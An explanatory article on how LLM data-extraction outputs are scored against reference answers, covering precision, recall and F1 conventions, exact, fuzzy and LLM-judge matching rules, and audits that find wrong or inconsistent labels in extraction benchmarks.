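# Scoring LLM Data Extraction Against Imperfect Reference Answers

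## What an extraction score compares

Data extraction means turning a document into values for a fixed list of fields. A clerk does it when copying the date and total of an invoice into a ledger, and so does a researcher who notes the number of patients in a clinical trial report. Companies, hospitals and research groups now give much of this work to large language models, which can read a contract or a scanned form and return the requested values in a structured format. To find out how often the output is right, people usually prepare a set of answers, run the model on the same documents and report how often the model's values match them. Many people call the prepared answers the "ground truth" or "gold standard". The more neutral term is reference answers, and the collection is a reference set.

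Reference answers can be wrong, missing, outdated or disputable, and the score then mixes the model's errors with the reference's. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades, because they often have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older one that also makes mistakes. Working out one score by hand shows where the problem arises.

### One invoice, five fields

A buyer wants five fields from a one-page invoice. The invoice includes four of them but has no purchase order number, so the reference answer for that field is blank.

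| Field | Reference answer | Model's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 2041 | 2041 | match |
| Date | 14 March 2026 | 14 March 2026 | match |
| Supplier | Harlow Paper | Harlow Paper | match |
| Total | 1,200.00 | 1,000.00 | mismatch |
| Purchase order number | blank | blank | both blank |

The model copied the sum before tax. Each row is an item, meaning one field in one document, and a matching rule decides whether its two entries count as the same. Any sensible rule gives the same results on this invoice, but the choice of rule matters much more for names and free text.

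A true positive is a value from the model that matches the reference, and there are three. A false positive is a value from the model that matches nothing in the reference, here the 1,000.00. A false negative is a reference value that the model failed to return, here the 1,200.00. The single mistake about the total therefore counts twice. Google Cloud's *Evaluate performance*, the documentation for a commercial extraction service, defines the three counts this way, and most extraction studies do much the same. The purchase order number, blank in both the model's output and the reference, is a true negative.

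The standard measures follow from the counts:

- Precision is the share of the model's values that match: 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.
- Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of the reference's values that the model found: 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the true positives divided by twice the true positives plus both kinds of error: 6 / (6 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.
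- Specificity is the share of absent fields that the model left blank: 1 / 1.
- Field accuracy is the share of all items that match, blanks included: 4 / 5 = 0.80.
- Document accuracy is the share of documents with every field right: 0 / 1.

Other single mistakes on the same invoice give different results.

| The model's only mistake | Precision | Recall | F1 | Field accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
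| Wrong total | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Total left blank | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Invented purchase order number | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Field accuracy treats wrong, missing and invented values alike. F1 penalizes a wrong value most, which seems reasonable for an invoice, since a blank total prompts someone to check the page and a wrong one may get paid. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates omissions from invented values, because an invented value passes false information to the next system, while an omission only loses something true. A score that ignores this difference can penalize good behaviour. Stanford RCpedia's *LLM Benchmarks for Researchers*, a guide based on extracting television listings from scanned newspapers, describes a test in which models were instructed never to guess and to return a blank for illegible text.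 GPT-5 did so and scored zero on those items, while models that guessed got partial credit for letters that happened to match the answer.

### Conventions that move the number

Studies count wrong values differently. *From archive to resource* (2026), which tested extraction from old study reports, counts a wrong value only as a false positive. On the invoice, this raises recall to 1.00 and F1 to 0.86, even though the model's output is the same.

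Scores also depend on how blank fields are counted. *Bundesrecht* (2026), a study of references to German statutes, computes F1 without rows that are empty in both the reference and the model's output, on the ground that standard extraction scoring does not define true negatives. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) also leaves them out, arguing that matching blanks are poor evidence of correct extraction. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench* (a different benchmark from Ferguson's, with the same name), give a model credit for correctly leaving an absent field blank. Under their rule the invoice has four correct cells out of five, and F1 becomes 0.80. The definition of "field accuracy" varies too. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) drops every field that the model declines to answer from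 the denominator, so a model that left the invoice total blank would score three out of three.

The score also depends on the size of the unit compared. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026) scores course records by joining each course's academic field, name, grade and credits into one string. One wrong grade therefore makes the whole row wrong, which counts as both a false positive and a false negative. The method of averaging across documents also affects the score. If a model gets all five fields right in one document and 800 of 1,000 in another, pooling the fields gives about 80%, while averaging the two documents' scores gives 90%.

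Document accuracy is usually far below the field-level scores. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on 995 short emails, each with about six values to extract. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.96 but a document score of 0.52, meaning that about half the emails had every value right. If each value had a 96% chance of being right, independently of the others, more than three-quarters of the emails would have been perfect. Part of the gap arises because this F1 gives partial credit for near-miss strings and a quarter of its weight goes to returning the right field names.

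On much longer documents, a model can get more documents entirely right than its F1 suggests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 100 difficult documents for *ExtractBench Pro*, with an average of more than 1,400 values each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a mean F1 of 96.3% and extracted 59 documents without an error. If its errors were scattered at random, it would have got almost none of the longer documents entirely right, so the errors must be concentrated in some documents. A single mistake can cause many errors. For example, in one report of investment holdings, a note on page 2 says that a later restatement replaces earlier tables in full, and a model that misses the note gets 308 of 3,986 fields wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower F1, 93.1%, but 61 perfect documents. A difference of two documents in a single run is too small to rank the two models.

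### Where reference answers come from

Whichever measure a study picks, half of the comparison is the reference set, and evaluators get theirs in four main ways.

Some studies get their reference answers by having people read the documents. Ferguson and colleagues spent 67.9 hours on 35 documents, and seven company filings with 369 fields took about eight hours apiece. Over that many hours of copying, people misread figures, skip entries and gradually change how they apply the instructions. The instructions may also allow more than one answer. The Stanford team had to decide whether the "first program" in a listing was "Baywatch Hawaii" or "Baywatch Hawaii" with its episode title and broadcast codes, and it kept a separate reference set for each task and version of the prompt.

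It takes less work to score models against an existing database that was built for another purpose. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) uses a dataset that researchers curated for an earlier study of intercropping, the practice of growing two crops in one field. Because such a database was built for its first users' needs, it may lack values that the documents contain, or hold values that someone later converted or updated. The 2026 paper labels a model's value a "hallucination" whenever the matching cell in the dataset is empty, but an empty cell shows only that the curators recorded nothing there. *From archive to resource* likewise counts a value as a false positive where no curated value exists.

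Evaluators can also start with the answers and write the documents afterwards. For LLMStructBench, GPT-4o produced filled-in records for five office tasks, such as sick-leave requests and equipment loans, and then turned each record into an email. An email written this way may not state every answer, so Tenckhoff and colleagues checked the results by hand, corrected some entries and discarded whole scenarios in which the email and record did not match. They also gave up on more deeply nested records because the emails kept leaving out crucial values. ExtractBench Pro avoids some of these problems by using deterministic code to generate both the document and the answers from the same data. Its developers still investigated fields that many systems got wrong, since a bad annotation or a rendering fault can cause such errors.

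In the remaining method, models draft the answers and people correct them. For real business documents, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues run several extraction systems and accept the values on which all of them agree. Two coding agents review the disagreements, and a human annotator reviews any case where the agents differ or are unsure. They don't use a single system's output as the reference, because it would repeat that system's mistakes and favour it in the ranking. Using several systems reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the systems can all make the same error, and the values they agree on get the least scrutiny.

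### Faithful to the document, or true of the world

An extracted value can be "correct" because it matches the document or because it is true of the world. Suppose the paper supplier added up the lines wrongly, so the invoice total is 1,200.00 but the buyer owes 1,150.00. If a model returns 1,200.00, its output counts as correct when the reference comes from a person reading the page, but as an error when the reference comes from the buyer's ledger, where an accountant has already fixed the sum.

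Most extraction benchmarks test whether answers are faithful to the document. For example, some of the tax forms in Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues' collection have social security numbers masked with Xs, and the reference answers keep the Xs. But a figure printed clearly on the page can still be a wrong answer, like the superseded values in the holdings report above.

In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) compared how well language models, a rule-based program and eight radiologists extracted 14 fields from 2,923 written reports of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. They were unusually explicit that they defined the reference by the text of the report rather than the scan. If a radiologist overlooked a clot and wrote that there was no embolism, "no embolism" is the right extraction. The study therefore measures how accurately each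 method extracts what the report says, not whether the patient had a clot.

How the study built its reference affects how far to trust the scores. The rule-based program checked 40,922 entries for exact matches to a list of permitted values. It marked 146 as missing, which the study excluded, and 769 as invalid, meaning they contained information in the wrong form. Two senior radiologists, who had not seen the language models' outputs, read those 769, corrected 647 and left 122 as unresolvable. Every other entry went into the reference as the program had read it.

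Against this reference, the radiologists had an accuracy of 99.5% but an F1 of 0.92, probably because about seven in ten reports showed no embolism and most entries were easy negatives. The best language models reached an F1 of 0.98. A hybrid that kept the program's valid entries and used a language model only for the invalid ones did best, with 99.8% accuracy and an F1 of 0.99. But the reference kept those same valid entries, so the hybrid matched it automatically on about 98% of items. The hybrid's score is good evidence that language models can repair most of the entries on which the rules failed. It is much weaker evidence that the hybrid beats radiologists, who labelled every field themselves and were marked wrong wherever they differed from the program.

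Fink and colleagues compared a sample of 400 unread entries with the radiologists' independent labels. One differed, and the mistake was the radiologist's. Although they found no program errors in the 400, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, which is more than the radiologists' overall measured error rate of 0.5%. They also opened the report only where the program and the radiologist disagreed, so they could not catch a mistake that both had made. That risk is probably small for exact matches in a rigid template, but few other extraction tasks are so regular.

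Regulators of medical tests address this partly by using different terms for different comparisons. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present. When a test is compared with anything less, the calculations are the same, but the results are called "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". The guidance points out that two tests can agree and both be wrong, and that when they disagree, the new test is not necessarily at fault.

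In the invoice example, if the annotator had also copied the sum before tax as the total, the model's wrong total of 1,000.00 would match the reference, and field accuracy would be five out of five with only four fields right. If the annotator had mistyped the date instead, the model's correct date would be marked wrong. The observed score is the share of items on which output and reference agree, while true accuracy is the share on which the output is right. An evaluator can treat the observed score as true accuracy only if the reference is right.

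## How an output is matched to the reference answer

On the invoice, 1,000.00 and 1,200.00 are clearly different amounts. But a model might return the date as "2026-03-14" where the reference has "14 March 2026", or give the supplier as "Harlow Paper Ltd" where the reference writes the name differently. A program then has to decide whether the two values are the same. Its matching rule can reject a right answer, which lowers the score, or accept a wrong one, which raises it.

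The program has to read an output before it can compare it with the reference answer. When Ferguson and colleagues ran six models on their 35 documents, 103 of the 210 attempts gave no usable output, and every field in those attempts counted as wrong. Of these, 31 failed because of a stray comma before a closing bracket, which is not allowed in strict JSON, the usual format for structured data. Counted this way, the models passed 4.6% of all fields, compared with 72.9% of the fields in readable outputs. The 72.9% figure overstates the models' accuracy because the readable outputs came mostly from easier documents. The 4.6% figure does not separate wrong values from formatting errors, 41 empty replies, and 20 attempts on documents that exceeded a provider's page limit.

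### Normalisation, exact match and tolerance

Normalisation rewrites both values in a common form, for example dates as year-month-day, numbers without thousands separators and text in lower case. This removes differences that don't matter, but it relies on assumptions about what the characters mean. "03/04/2026" is 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. "1.200" is 1,200 on a German invoice and 1.2 on an English one. Stripping leading zeros makes invoice numbers 0041 and 41 identical, and lower-casing does the same to mg (milligram) and Mg (megagram, or tonne).

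Exact match requires identical strings. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many right ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), people judged 141 answers that language models gave to open-ended factual questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Free-form answers vary more in wording than extracted values such as invoice numbers, so exact match should reject a smaller share of right answers in most extraction work.

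No single matching rule suits every field, so ExtractBench, by Ferguson and colleagues, specifies each field's rule in the field list. Identifiers and codes must match exactly, while units and status labels may differ in capitalization. Counts must be exact, but money amounts may be off by up to 0.1%. Text that is likely to contain typing errors is compared using a string-similarity score with a pass mark of 0.8. For free text, a language model judges whether the two values mean the same, with a pass mark of 0.7, and whoever writes the field list can add instructions, such as treating "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equal.

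A tolerance has to fit the quantity. For the invoice total of 1,200.00, a tolerance of 0.1% is 1.20, so 1,201.00 passes and 1,000.00 fails, which seems about right. For a loan of five million, the same tolerance allows an error of 5,000. If it is applied to a year by mistake, it accepts 2024 for 2026, because 0.1% of 2026 is slightly more than two. It also rejects reasonable rounding, such as "1.2 million" for 1,204,300, which is off by about 0.36%.

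### Similar strings

Fuzzy matching accepts strings that are nearly the same. Most versions start from the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. *ANLS* (2024), which defines a score for document-processing models, converts the distance into a similarity:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

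Some evaluators score an output by its text similarity to the reference answer, which is one minus the number of character edits between them divided by the length of the longer string. They give no credit below 0.5 and partial credit above. Others, such as ExtractBench, accept an output if its similarity reaches a set threshold. With either method, a wrong invoice total can score higher than the right supplier name. "1,200.00" and "1,000.00" differ in one character out of eight, so their similarity is 0.875. "Harlow Paper Ltd" and "Harlow Paper" name the same supplier, but the first has four more characters, so their similarity is only 0.75.

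A second kind of fuzzy rule compares the shorter string with each stretch of the longer one and scores the best match. This keeps extra words from lowering the score, but it also gives a perfect score to any short value that happens to appear inside a longer one.

| Reference | Output | Right? | Exact match | Edit distance, pass mark 0.8 | Best-fitting stretch, pass mark 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
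| 1,200.00 | 1,000.00 | no | rejects | accepts (0.88) | accepts (88) |
| Harlow Paper | Harlow Paper Ltd | yes | rejects | rejects (0.75) | accepts (100) |
| 14 March 2026 | 2026-03-14 | yes | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Faux leather | Leather | no | rejects | rejects (0.58) | accepts (100) |
| XL | L | no | rejects | rejects (0.50) | accepts (100) |

In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026) extracted bond terms for the German central bank, which has to check whether a security is acceptable as collateral. They scored the same outputs with a fuzzy rule and with a language model as judge. The judge's scores were at least as high as the fuzzy rule's on every field except the principal amount, the only mainly numeric one. They attribute this to the fuzzy rule, which rates "USD 10.000,00" and "USD 100.000,00" as very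 similar although one is ten times the other. They still found the fuzzy rule surprisingly good for its simplicity, and would choose it first for English documents with a single right answer and no large numbers.

Some evaluators accept an output if it contains the reference. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) does so only if the reference appears as a run of whole words or word pieces and the answer is short enough. The answer may be up to five times as long as the reference or fifteen words or word pieces longer, whichever is larger. Without this limit, a model could pass by copying out the entire passage. Even with it, "either 1,000.00 or 1,200.00" would pass if one of those amounts were the reference. In the test by Feng and colleagues, containment cut the number of wrongly rejected answers from 48 to 19 but accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones.

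### The MAVE study

In *Beyond Exact Match* (July 2026), Dwivedi and Soni measured how much the choice of matching rule can change a score. They took 200 products from MAVE, a public collection of about 2.2 million product listings with labelled attributes. The sample had 40 products each from electronics, clothing, home, sports and food. They asked two inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for each product's brand, colour, size and material, using four prompting strategies: a bare instruction, three worked examples, an explicit output schema, and a definition of each attribute. This produced 6,400 predictions. They scored each one by exact match, after lower-casing and trimming spaces, and by the best-fitting-stretch rule with a pass mark of 80.

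| Mean F1 over the four prompts | Exact match | Fuzzy match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.496 | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.622 |

Switching from exact to fuzzy matching raised the two models' scores by 0.121 and 0.109, while the models differed by only 0.005 under the fuzzy rule. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that evaluation method matters about 23 times as much as the choice of model, though their abstract gives "five times" for the same two numbers. The ratio depends heavily on what they chose to compare. Under exact match the models were 0.017 apart, so the ratio falls to about seven, and replacing either with a stronger model would presumably shrink it further. Still, a reader who compared one model's fuzzy score with the other's exact score would wrongly infer a large difference in ability.

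The matching rule also changes how much a prompt appears to help. Compared with the bare instruction, worked examples raised Gemini's score from 0.493 to 0.556 under exact match, but only from 0.618 to 0.639 under fuzzy match. The gain is about two-thirds smaller under fuzzy match, probably because the examples mostly taught the model how MAVE words its labels.

Although the paper defines F1 in the usual way, its F1 figures look like plain match rates. Exact match accepted 3,228 of the 6,400 predictions, or 0.504, which is also the average of the two models' exact-match F1 scores. The fuzzy rule accepted 3,965, or 0.620, which is likewise the average of their fuzzy-match F1 scores. Brands make up a large share of the accepted predictions under both rules. The paper reports perfect brand extraction and no disagreement between the rules on brands, so all 1,600 brand predictions passed both.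 Without them, the match rate is 34% under exact match and 49% under the fuzzy rule. The perfect brand score is puzzling, since the examples of outputs that failed exact match include "Fiji Natural Artesian" for "Fiji", which looks like a brand.

The strongest conclusion is Dwivedi and Soni's claim that MAVE has a "ground truth noise rate" of 23.2%. Exact match rejected 3,172 predictions, and the fuzzy rule accepted 737 of those (23.2%). They interpret this as the chance that a prediction rejected by exact match is correct, and so as a measure of noise in the labels.

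The figure of 737 measures the gap between two matching rules. It is computed without reading the product text, so it doesn't show whether any label is correct. Most of the paper's examples involve correct labels, such as "Queen" against "Queen size", "Cotton" against "100% cotton", and "65 inches" against "65-Inch". Others are unclear. If the label is "Mesh" and the model returns "Mesh and synthetic", the label may be incomplete or the model may have added a material, and we would have to read the listing to find out. The count also misses most labels that are wrong. If MAVE had "blue" for a red shirt, a model that correctly returned "red" would fail both rules and would not be counted.

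The denominator also exaggerates the figure. The 737 cases are 11.5% of all predictions, but the study has only 800 labels, each compared with eight outputs, so as few as 93 labels could account for all 737 cases.

To support their reading, Dwivedi and Soni inspected 50 "representative" cases by hand and found all 50 semantically correct. If these were a random sample, up to about 6% of the 737 extra matches could still be wrong, but they don't describe how they chose the cases. They also report a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.769 between the two rules, and take it as a sign that the fuzzy rule adds no random errors. But the kappa depends only on the three counts above, so it would be the same if all 737 extra matches were mistakes. The study is good evidence that exact match undercounts correct product attributes, but it doesn't estimate how many MAVE labels are wrong.

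### Language models as judges

String rules can't establish that "USA" means the United States or that the German "nachrangig" means "subordinated", so many evaluators ask a second language model whether the output matches the reference. The instructions given to this judge determine what counts as a match. Hamotskyi and colleagues instructed theirs to treat subtypes of a financial instrument as equivalent, and it accepted "Schuldverschreibungen" (debt securities) where the reference had the narrower "Inhaberschuldverschreibung" (bearer bond). That is fine for checking the general type of instrument, but wrong if the user needs to know whether the bond is a bearer bond.

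The amount of detail required for a match can greatly change the score. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested five models on 52 research papers and scored the same outputs at three levels. The strict level accepts only equivalent values. The medium level also accepts an output with more detail than the reference, and the lenient level accepts one with less, such as "children" for "children aged 5–18 years". When a model had to link a study's population with its size or location, the average F1 was 20.7% on the strict level, 42.7% on the medium and 71.3% on the lenient. For statistical findings, where a model had to link variables, units, methods and effect sizes, the range was much narrower, from 35.8% to 47.2%, because looser matching helps little when the model has linked the wrong items.

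*From archive to resource*, which tested extraction from old animal-study reports at Bayer and Roche, includes an example of the instructions given to its judge. Dates must match exactly, but "28 days", "32 days" and "4 weeks" count as partial matches for one another, as do overlapping number ranges such as "19-24" and "22-25". The judge treats filtered water and tap water as synonyms. The F1 calculation then counts every partial match as a full true positive. A toxicologist may well find these allowances sensible, but the resulting score of about 0.96 across Bayer's 44 fields isn't comparable with one from a stricter judge.

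Judges also make mistakes in applying their instructions. Tan and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 100 pairs, drawn equally from the judge's four possible verdicts. The annotators agreed with each other on 93%, and the judge agreed with their shared verdict on 85%. The 85% doesn't measure the judge's overall accuracy, because the sample over-represents rarer verdicts and leaves out pairs the annotators disagreed on. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, found 92.67% agreement between its judge and people on 300 answers.

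The direction of a judge's mistakes matters more than their number. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on answers to questions about statutes, and both had the official answer. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so it put the model's accuracy at 62.1%, while the human raters put it at 72.0%. Many of the rejected answers were correct but less specific than the official one. Feng and colleagues also found that a judge restricted to the references was too strict on 66 of 624 answers and too lenient on 5. Most of the strict errors came from incomplete references, so the judge was often applying a poor reference correctly.

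A judge can also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to questions from four collections with wrong ones, such as the name of a different goalkeeper. They then gave 13 judge models candidate answers that matched either the old reference or the new one. A judge that grades against the reference it receives should do equally well after the swap. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 49 percentage points, depending on the questions and the kind of swap. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, it fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. Most of the lost accuracy came from judges rejecting answers that matched the new reference, apparently because that reference contradicted what they had learned in training. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on those science questions from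 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

Newer judges that reason before answering do much better. GPT-5 lost at most three points. The reasoning version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14 points on science questions where the ordinary version lost 49. But evaluators tend to pick cheap judges because they need thousands of verdicts. Hamotskyi and colleagues used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and had no human labels to check it against.

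All of these measurements except Tan's come from question answering. A judge won't have learned the total on a paper supplier's invoice in training, so it will probably follow the reference. It is more likely to override the reference on fields that overlap with public knowledge, such as a company's headquarters or a drug's maker, particularly when the document is old or mistaken. It may then mark a faithful extraction wrong because the facts have changed since the document was written. If the reference is wrong, overriding it can produce the right verdict by accident.

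### Lists

An invoice usually has several lines, so a program must decide which extracted line to compare with which reference line. If it compares them by position, a model that skips the first line is marked wrong on every later one. Programs commonly avoid this with one-to-one alignment, which scores the similarity of every possible pair of lines and picks the pairing with the highest total, often using the Hungarian algorithm. Each line can match only once, so repeating a correct line doesn't raise the score. Unmatched output lines lower precision, and unmatched reference lines lower recall.

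Suppose the reference for an invoice lists copy paper at 600.00 and envelopes at 400.00, and the model swaps the two prices. A comparison that pools all values would score the output four out of four. *KIEval* (2025) avoids this error by matching whole groups of fields before it counts the values inside them. Its value-level F1 here would be one half, and its group-level F1, which counts a line only if every field in it is correct, would be zero.

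Partial credit can give a wrong value a high score. *SCRIBES* (2025), which extracts facts from web pages, adds up the character similarity of the aligned pairs and divides by the number of extracted facts for precision, or of reference facts for recall. An output of "copy paper 400.00" therefore earns about 94% credit when the reference is "copy paper 600.00". Because of this, the paper also reports a version in which a language model gives each pair a yes or a no. *ListQA* (2026) aligns pairs by word overlap and then has a judge check each one. The judge accepts "title game" for "championship game" and withholds credit when most of the words match but the year is wrong.

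Ferguson and colleagues use a language model to align list items with the reference answer. It returns the matched pairs, the missed reference items and the spurious ones. Their program then scores the fields inside each pair. The list also counts as a field, so a model's score can understate how accurate its values are. On sports results, 90% of the outputs were readable but only 12.5% of the fields passed, because differences in the structure of the athletes' records made whole lists fail even where most individual values were right.

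### Omitted, invented or unrecorded

When either the output or the reference is blank, the program has to classify the item instead of comparing values. To separate omissions from invented values, ExtractBench distinguishes fields with a value, fields explicitly marked as empty, and fields the output leaves out. It treats a value as invented if the reference explicitly marks the field as empty.

*From archive to resource* counts a wrong value only as a false positive, while Hamotskyi and colleagues count it only as a false negative. Under the second method, the wrong total on the invoice would leave precision at 1.00 and reduce recall to 0.75. Value-level precision in Hamotskyi and colleagues' results falls only if the model returns something where the annotators marked nothing, so high precision there doesn't mean that the system rarely returns wrong values.

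The judge in *From archive to resource* has six verdicts, which the study then reduces to the usual four counts:

| Verdict | Curated reference | Model's value | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Carbon dioxide inhalation | Carbon dioxide inhalation | true positive |
| Partially Correct | Oral gavage | Oral | true positive |
| Incorrect | Provimi Kliba 3437 | Kliba Nafag #3436 | false positive |
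| Not Extracted | A named animal supplier | none | false negative |
| No Curation and Not Extracted | none | none | true negative |
| No Curation and Extracted | Not available | Fasted | false positive |

The last verdict, a false positive, can mean either that the model invented the value or that the curator overlooked it in a long report. It is a reasonable default in this study because "Not Available" is meant to show that a person looked and found nothing. According to the study, items with no extractable or no curated value may explain why precision fell from 97.9% on the 205 reports used to develop the prompts to 95.1% on 39 new ones.

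Bayer's curators filled some gaps from study directors' records and laboratory systems. When a model reads only the report and correctly finds nothing there, it is marked "Not Extracted", which counts as a miss. Conversely, the prompt for the animals' strain tells the model to assume Beagle if the report mentions dogs but no strain, and that guess counts as a correct extraction when the curated answer is Beagle.

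## Wrong and inconsistent reference answers

A matching rule can check whether two values agree, but someone has to go back to the document to check whether the reference answer is right. Several groups have done this for well-known reference sets and found two kinds of fault. Some reference answers are wrong, meaning that the document contradicts them, such as an invoice total of 1,000.00 where the page has 1,200.00. Others are inconsistent, meaning that annotators treated similar cases differently. Given an undefined field called "date", one annotator may record the day the supplier issued the invoice and another the day the goods arrived. Both dates are on the page, but a model that always returns the issue date will lose marks on the second annotator's invoices.

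### How the faults arise

The simplest cause of a wrong reference answer is a copying mistake. *Development and Validation of Automated Visual Field Report Extraction Platform* compared software with people who copied numbers from eye-test reports. The people's error rates reached 10% to 15% in some categories, possibly because the reports fit many numbers into a small space.

Annotators also make slips in more skilled work. Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether a model can turn a question into a database query, and the reference answer is a query that a person wrote. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the weather around latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The annotator entered the latitude first, but the SQL function expects the longitude first, so the reference query looks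 up the weather in north-western Ukraine.

Annotators have to calculate the values of some fields because the document doesn't state them. Jin and colleagues found reference queries for a medical database that calculated a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. In January 2020, this method gave an age of 70 for a patient born in December 1950, who was actually 69. Many extraction fields require similar calculations, such as the end date of a lease that gives only a start date and a duration.

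Programs and models that write reference answers also make mistakes, and one fault can make many answers wrong. The reference answers in MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations, were computed by code from values that GPT-4 extracted from patient notes. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an auditing agent flagged 279 of the 1,047 test answers, or 26.6%, as likely errors. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently read a haemoglobin value as albumin, which gave a figure no patient could have. In another, the code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of how conscious a patient is, counted one component twice. Doctors agreed with the agent in all seven of their reviews, but most of the 279 remain unconfirmed.

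Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, trace many wrong labels to mechanical rules. Some benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of two answers, and their builders create the worse answer by inserting an error into it. In one of these, the builders also forced some of the better answers to be short and paired them with detailed worse ones, so the answer marked as worse is sometimes more useful. Land and Bikel also found mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, unchanged in later benchmarks that reuse its questions.

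Vague definitions mostly produce inconsistency. Each annotator settles on a private reading of the field, and nobody notices until someone compares their answers.

### Cleanlab's audit of extraction benchmarks

The best-known audit of extraction benchmarks comes from Cleanlab, which sells software for detecting errors in data and model outputs. While testing models, its staff noticed that many apparent model errors were mistakes in the reference answers. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, reported that every public benchmark they examined was full of wrong and inconsistent answers. They printed examples from three of the benchmarks, with the source text next to each reference answer, in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026).

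One benchmark tests the extraction of personal information from short messages. One message tells a student to return some past questions "before the examination date, 18/01/1960". The reference answer lists 18/01/1960 as a date of birth and leaves the ordinary date field blank. A model that correctly extracts it as an ordinary date is marked wrong on two items, once for filling in the date and once for leaving the date of birth blank. Many of the messages read like templates filled with random values, so the label may record the type of value a program inserted rather than what the value means in the sentence.

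In a less clear example, a message tells a patient to complete a booking "using 3115476202224400 on our secured portal", and the reference answer labels the number as a credit card. Goh and Mueller call this an error because the number could be a reference code, but a sixteen-digit number used on a secure portal could just as well be a credit card number.

The reference answers in the FIRE benchmark, which covers financial news and company filings, are inconsistent. In a sentence about a company that acquired the "assets" and assumed certain liabilities of another, the reference lists "assets" as a financial entity but omits "liabilities". In a second sentence, a company acquires substantially all of another's assets, and the reference lists no financial entity. The reference also labels Louisiana a geopolitical entity in one sentence and Texas a location in another. None of these labels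 contradicts its sentence, but no single reading of the fields explains them all, so a model can only guess which label the reference contains.

The third benchmark consists of commercial leases. One lease runs for nine years and two months from 1 January 2006, so it ends on 28 February 2015, but its reference end date is a sentence stating that the lease shall end under the conditions in an article of the French commercial code. For another lease, the reference end date is "five years". A third contract gives its term as five years, from 1 January 2009 to 31 December 2014, which is six years. An attached certificate gives the end date as 31 December 2013, while the reference uses the 2014 date. The labels all look like passages copied from the contracts, which suggests that the original annotators were marking where the text deals with the end of the lease. If so, some of the labels were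 adequate for that purpose and became wrong when someone reused them as values.

Goh and Mueller give examples of errors but don't report how many items they checked or how many were wrong, so the error rate could be 1% or 40%. They also chose the examples, found suspect labels with Cleanlab's software, and work for Cleanlab, which benefits if people distrust their own data. They print each text with its label, so readers can confirm that most of the errors are real.

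Cleanlab then released four datasets with references it had checked by hand and with strong models. Two are cleaned versions of existing benchmarks. For the financial one, Goh and Mueller removed five ambiguous fields and merged the two kinds of place into one, leaving seven fields. They wrote the other two datasets, insurance claims and data tables, themselves. The table gives the field accuracy and then the document accuracy of five models from 2025, in per cent.

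| Dataset | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial entities | 92.2 / 58.0 | 94.9 / 70.0 | 91.9 / 55.7 | 88.7 / 42.2 | 93.5 / 62.4 |
| Personal information | 96.6 / 26.0 | 97.9 / 46.0 | 97.3 / 33.0 | 97.2 / 30.0 | 97.9 / 44.0 |
| Insurance claims | 75.0 / 33.3 | 76.7 / 30.0 | 75.8 / 30.0 | 77.5 / 40.0 | 77.5 / 30.0 |
| Data tables | 86.3 / 45.0 | 95.6 / 76.0 | 82.9 / 28.0 | 94.4 / 72.0 | 96.4 / 77.0 |

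The personal-information scores look high partly because that dataset has 56 fields and most are blank in any given message. Goh and Mueller's sample message has values in four fields, so a model that returned nothing would score 93% on it. The insurance scores are all multiples of 1/120, which fits a set of 30 claims with four main fields each. If that is right, the best and worst models differ by three fields.

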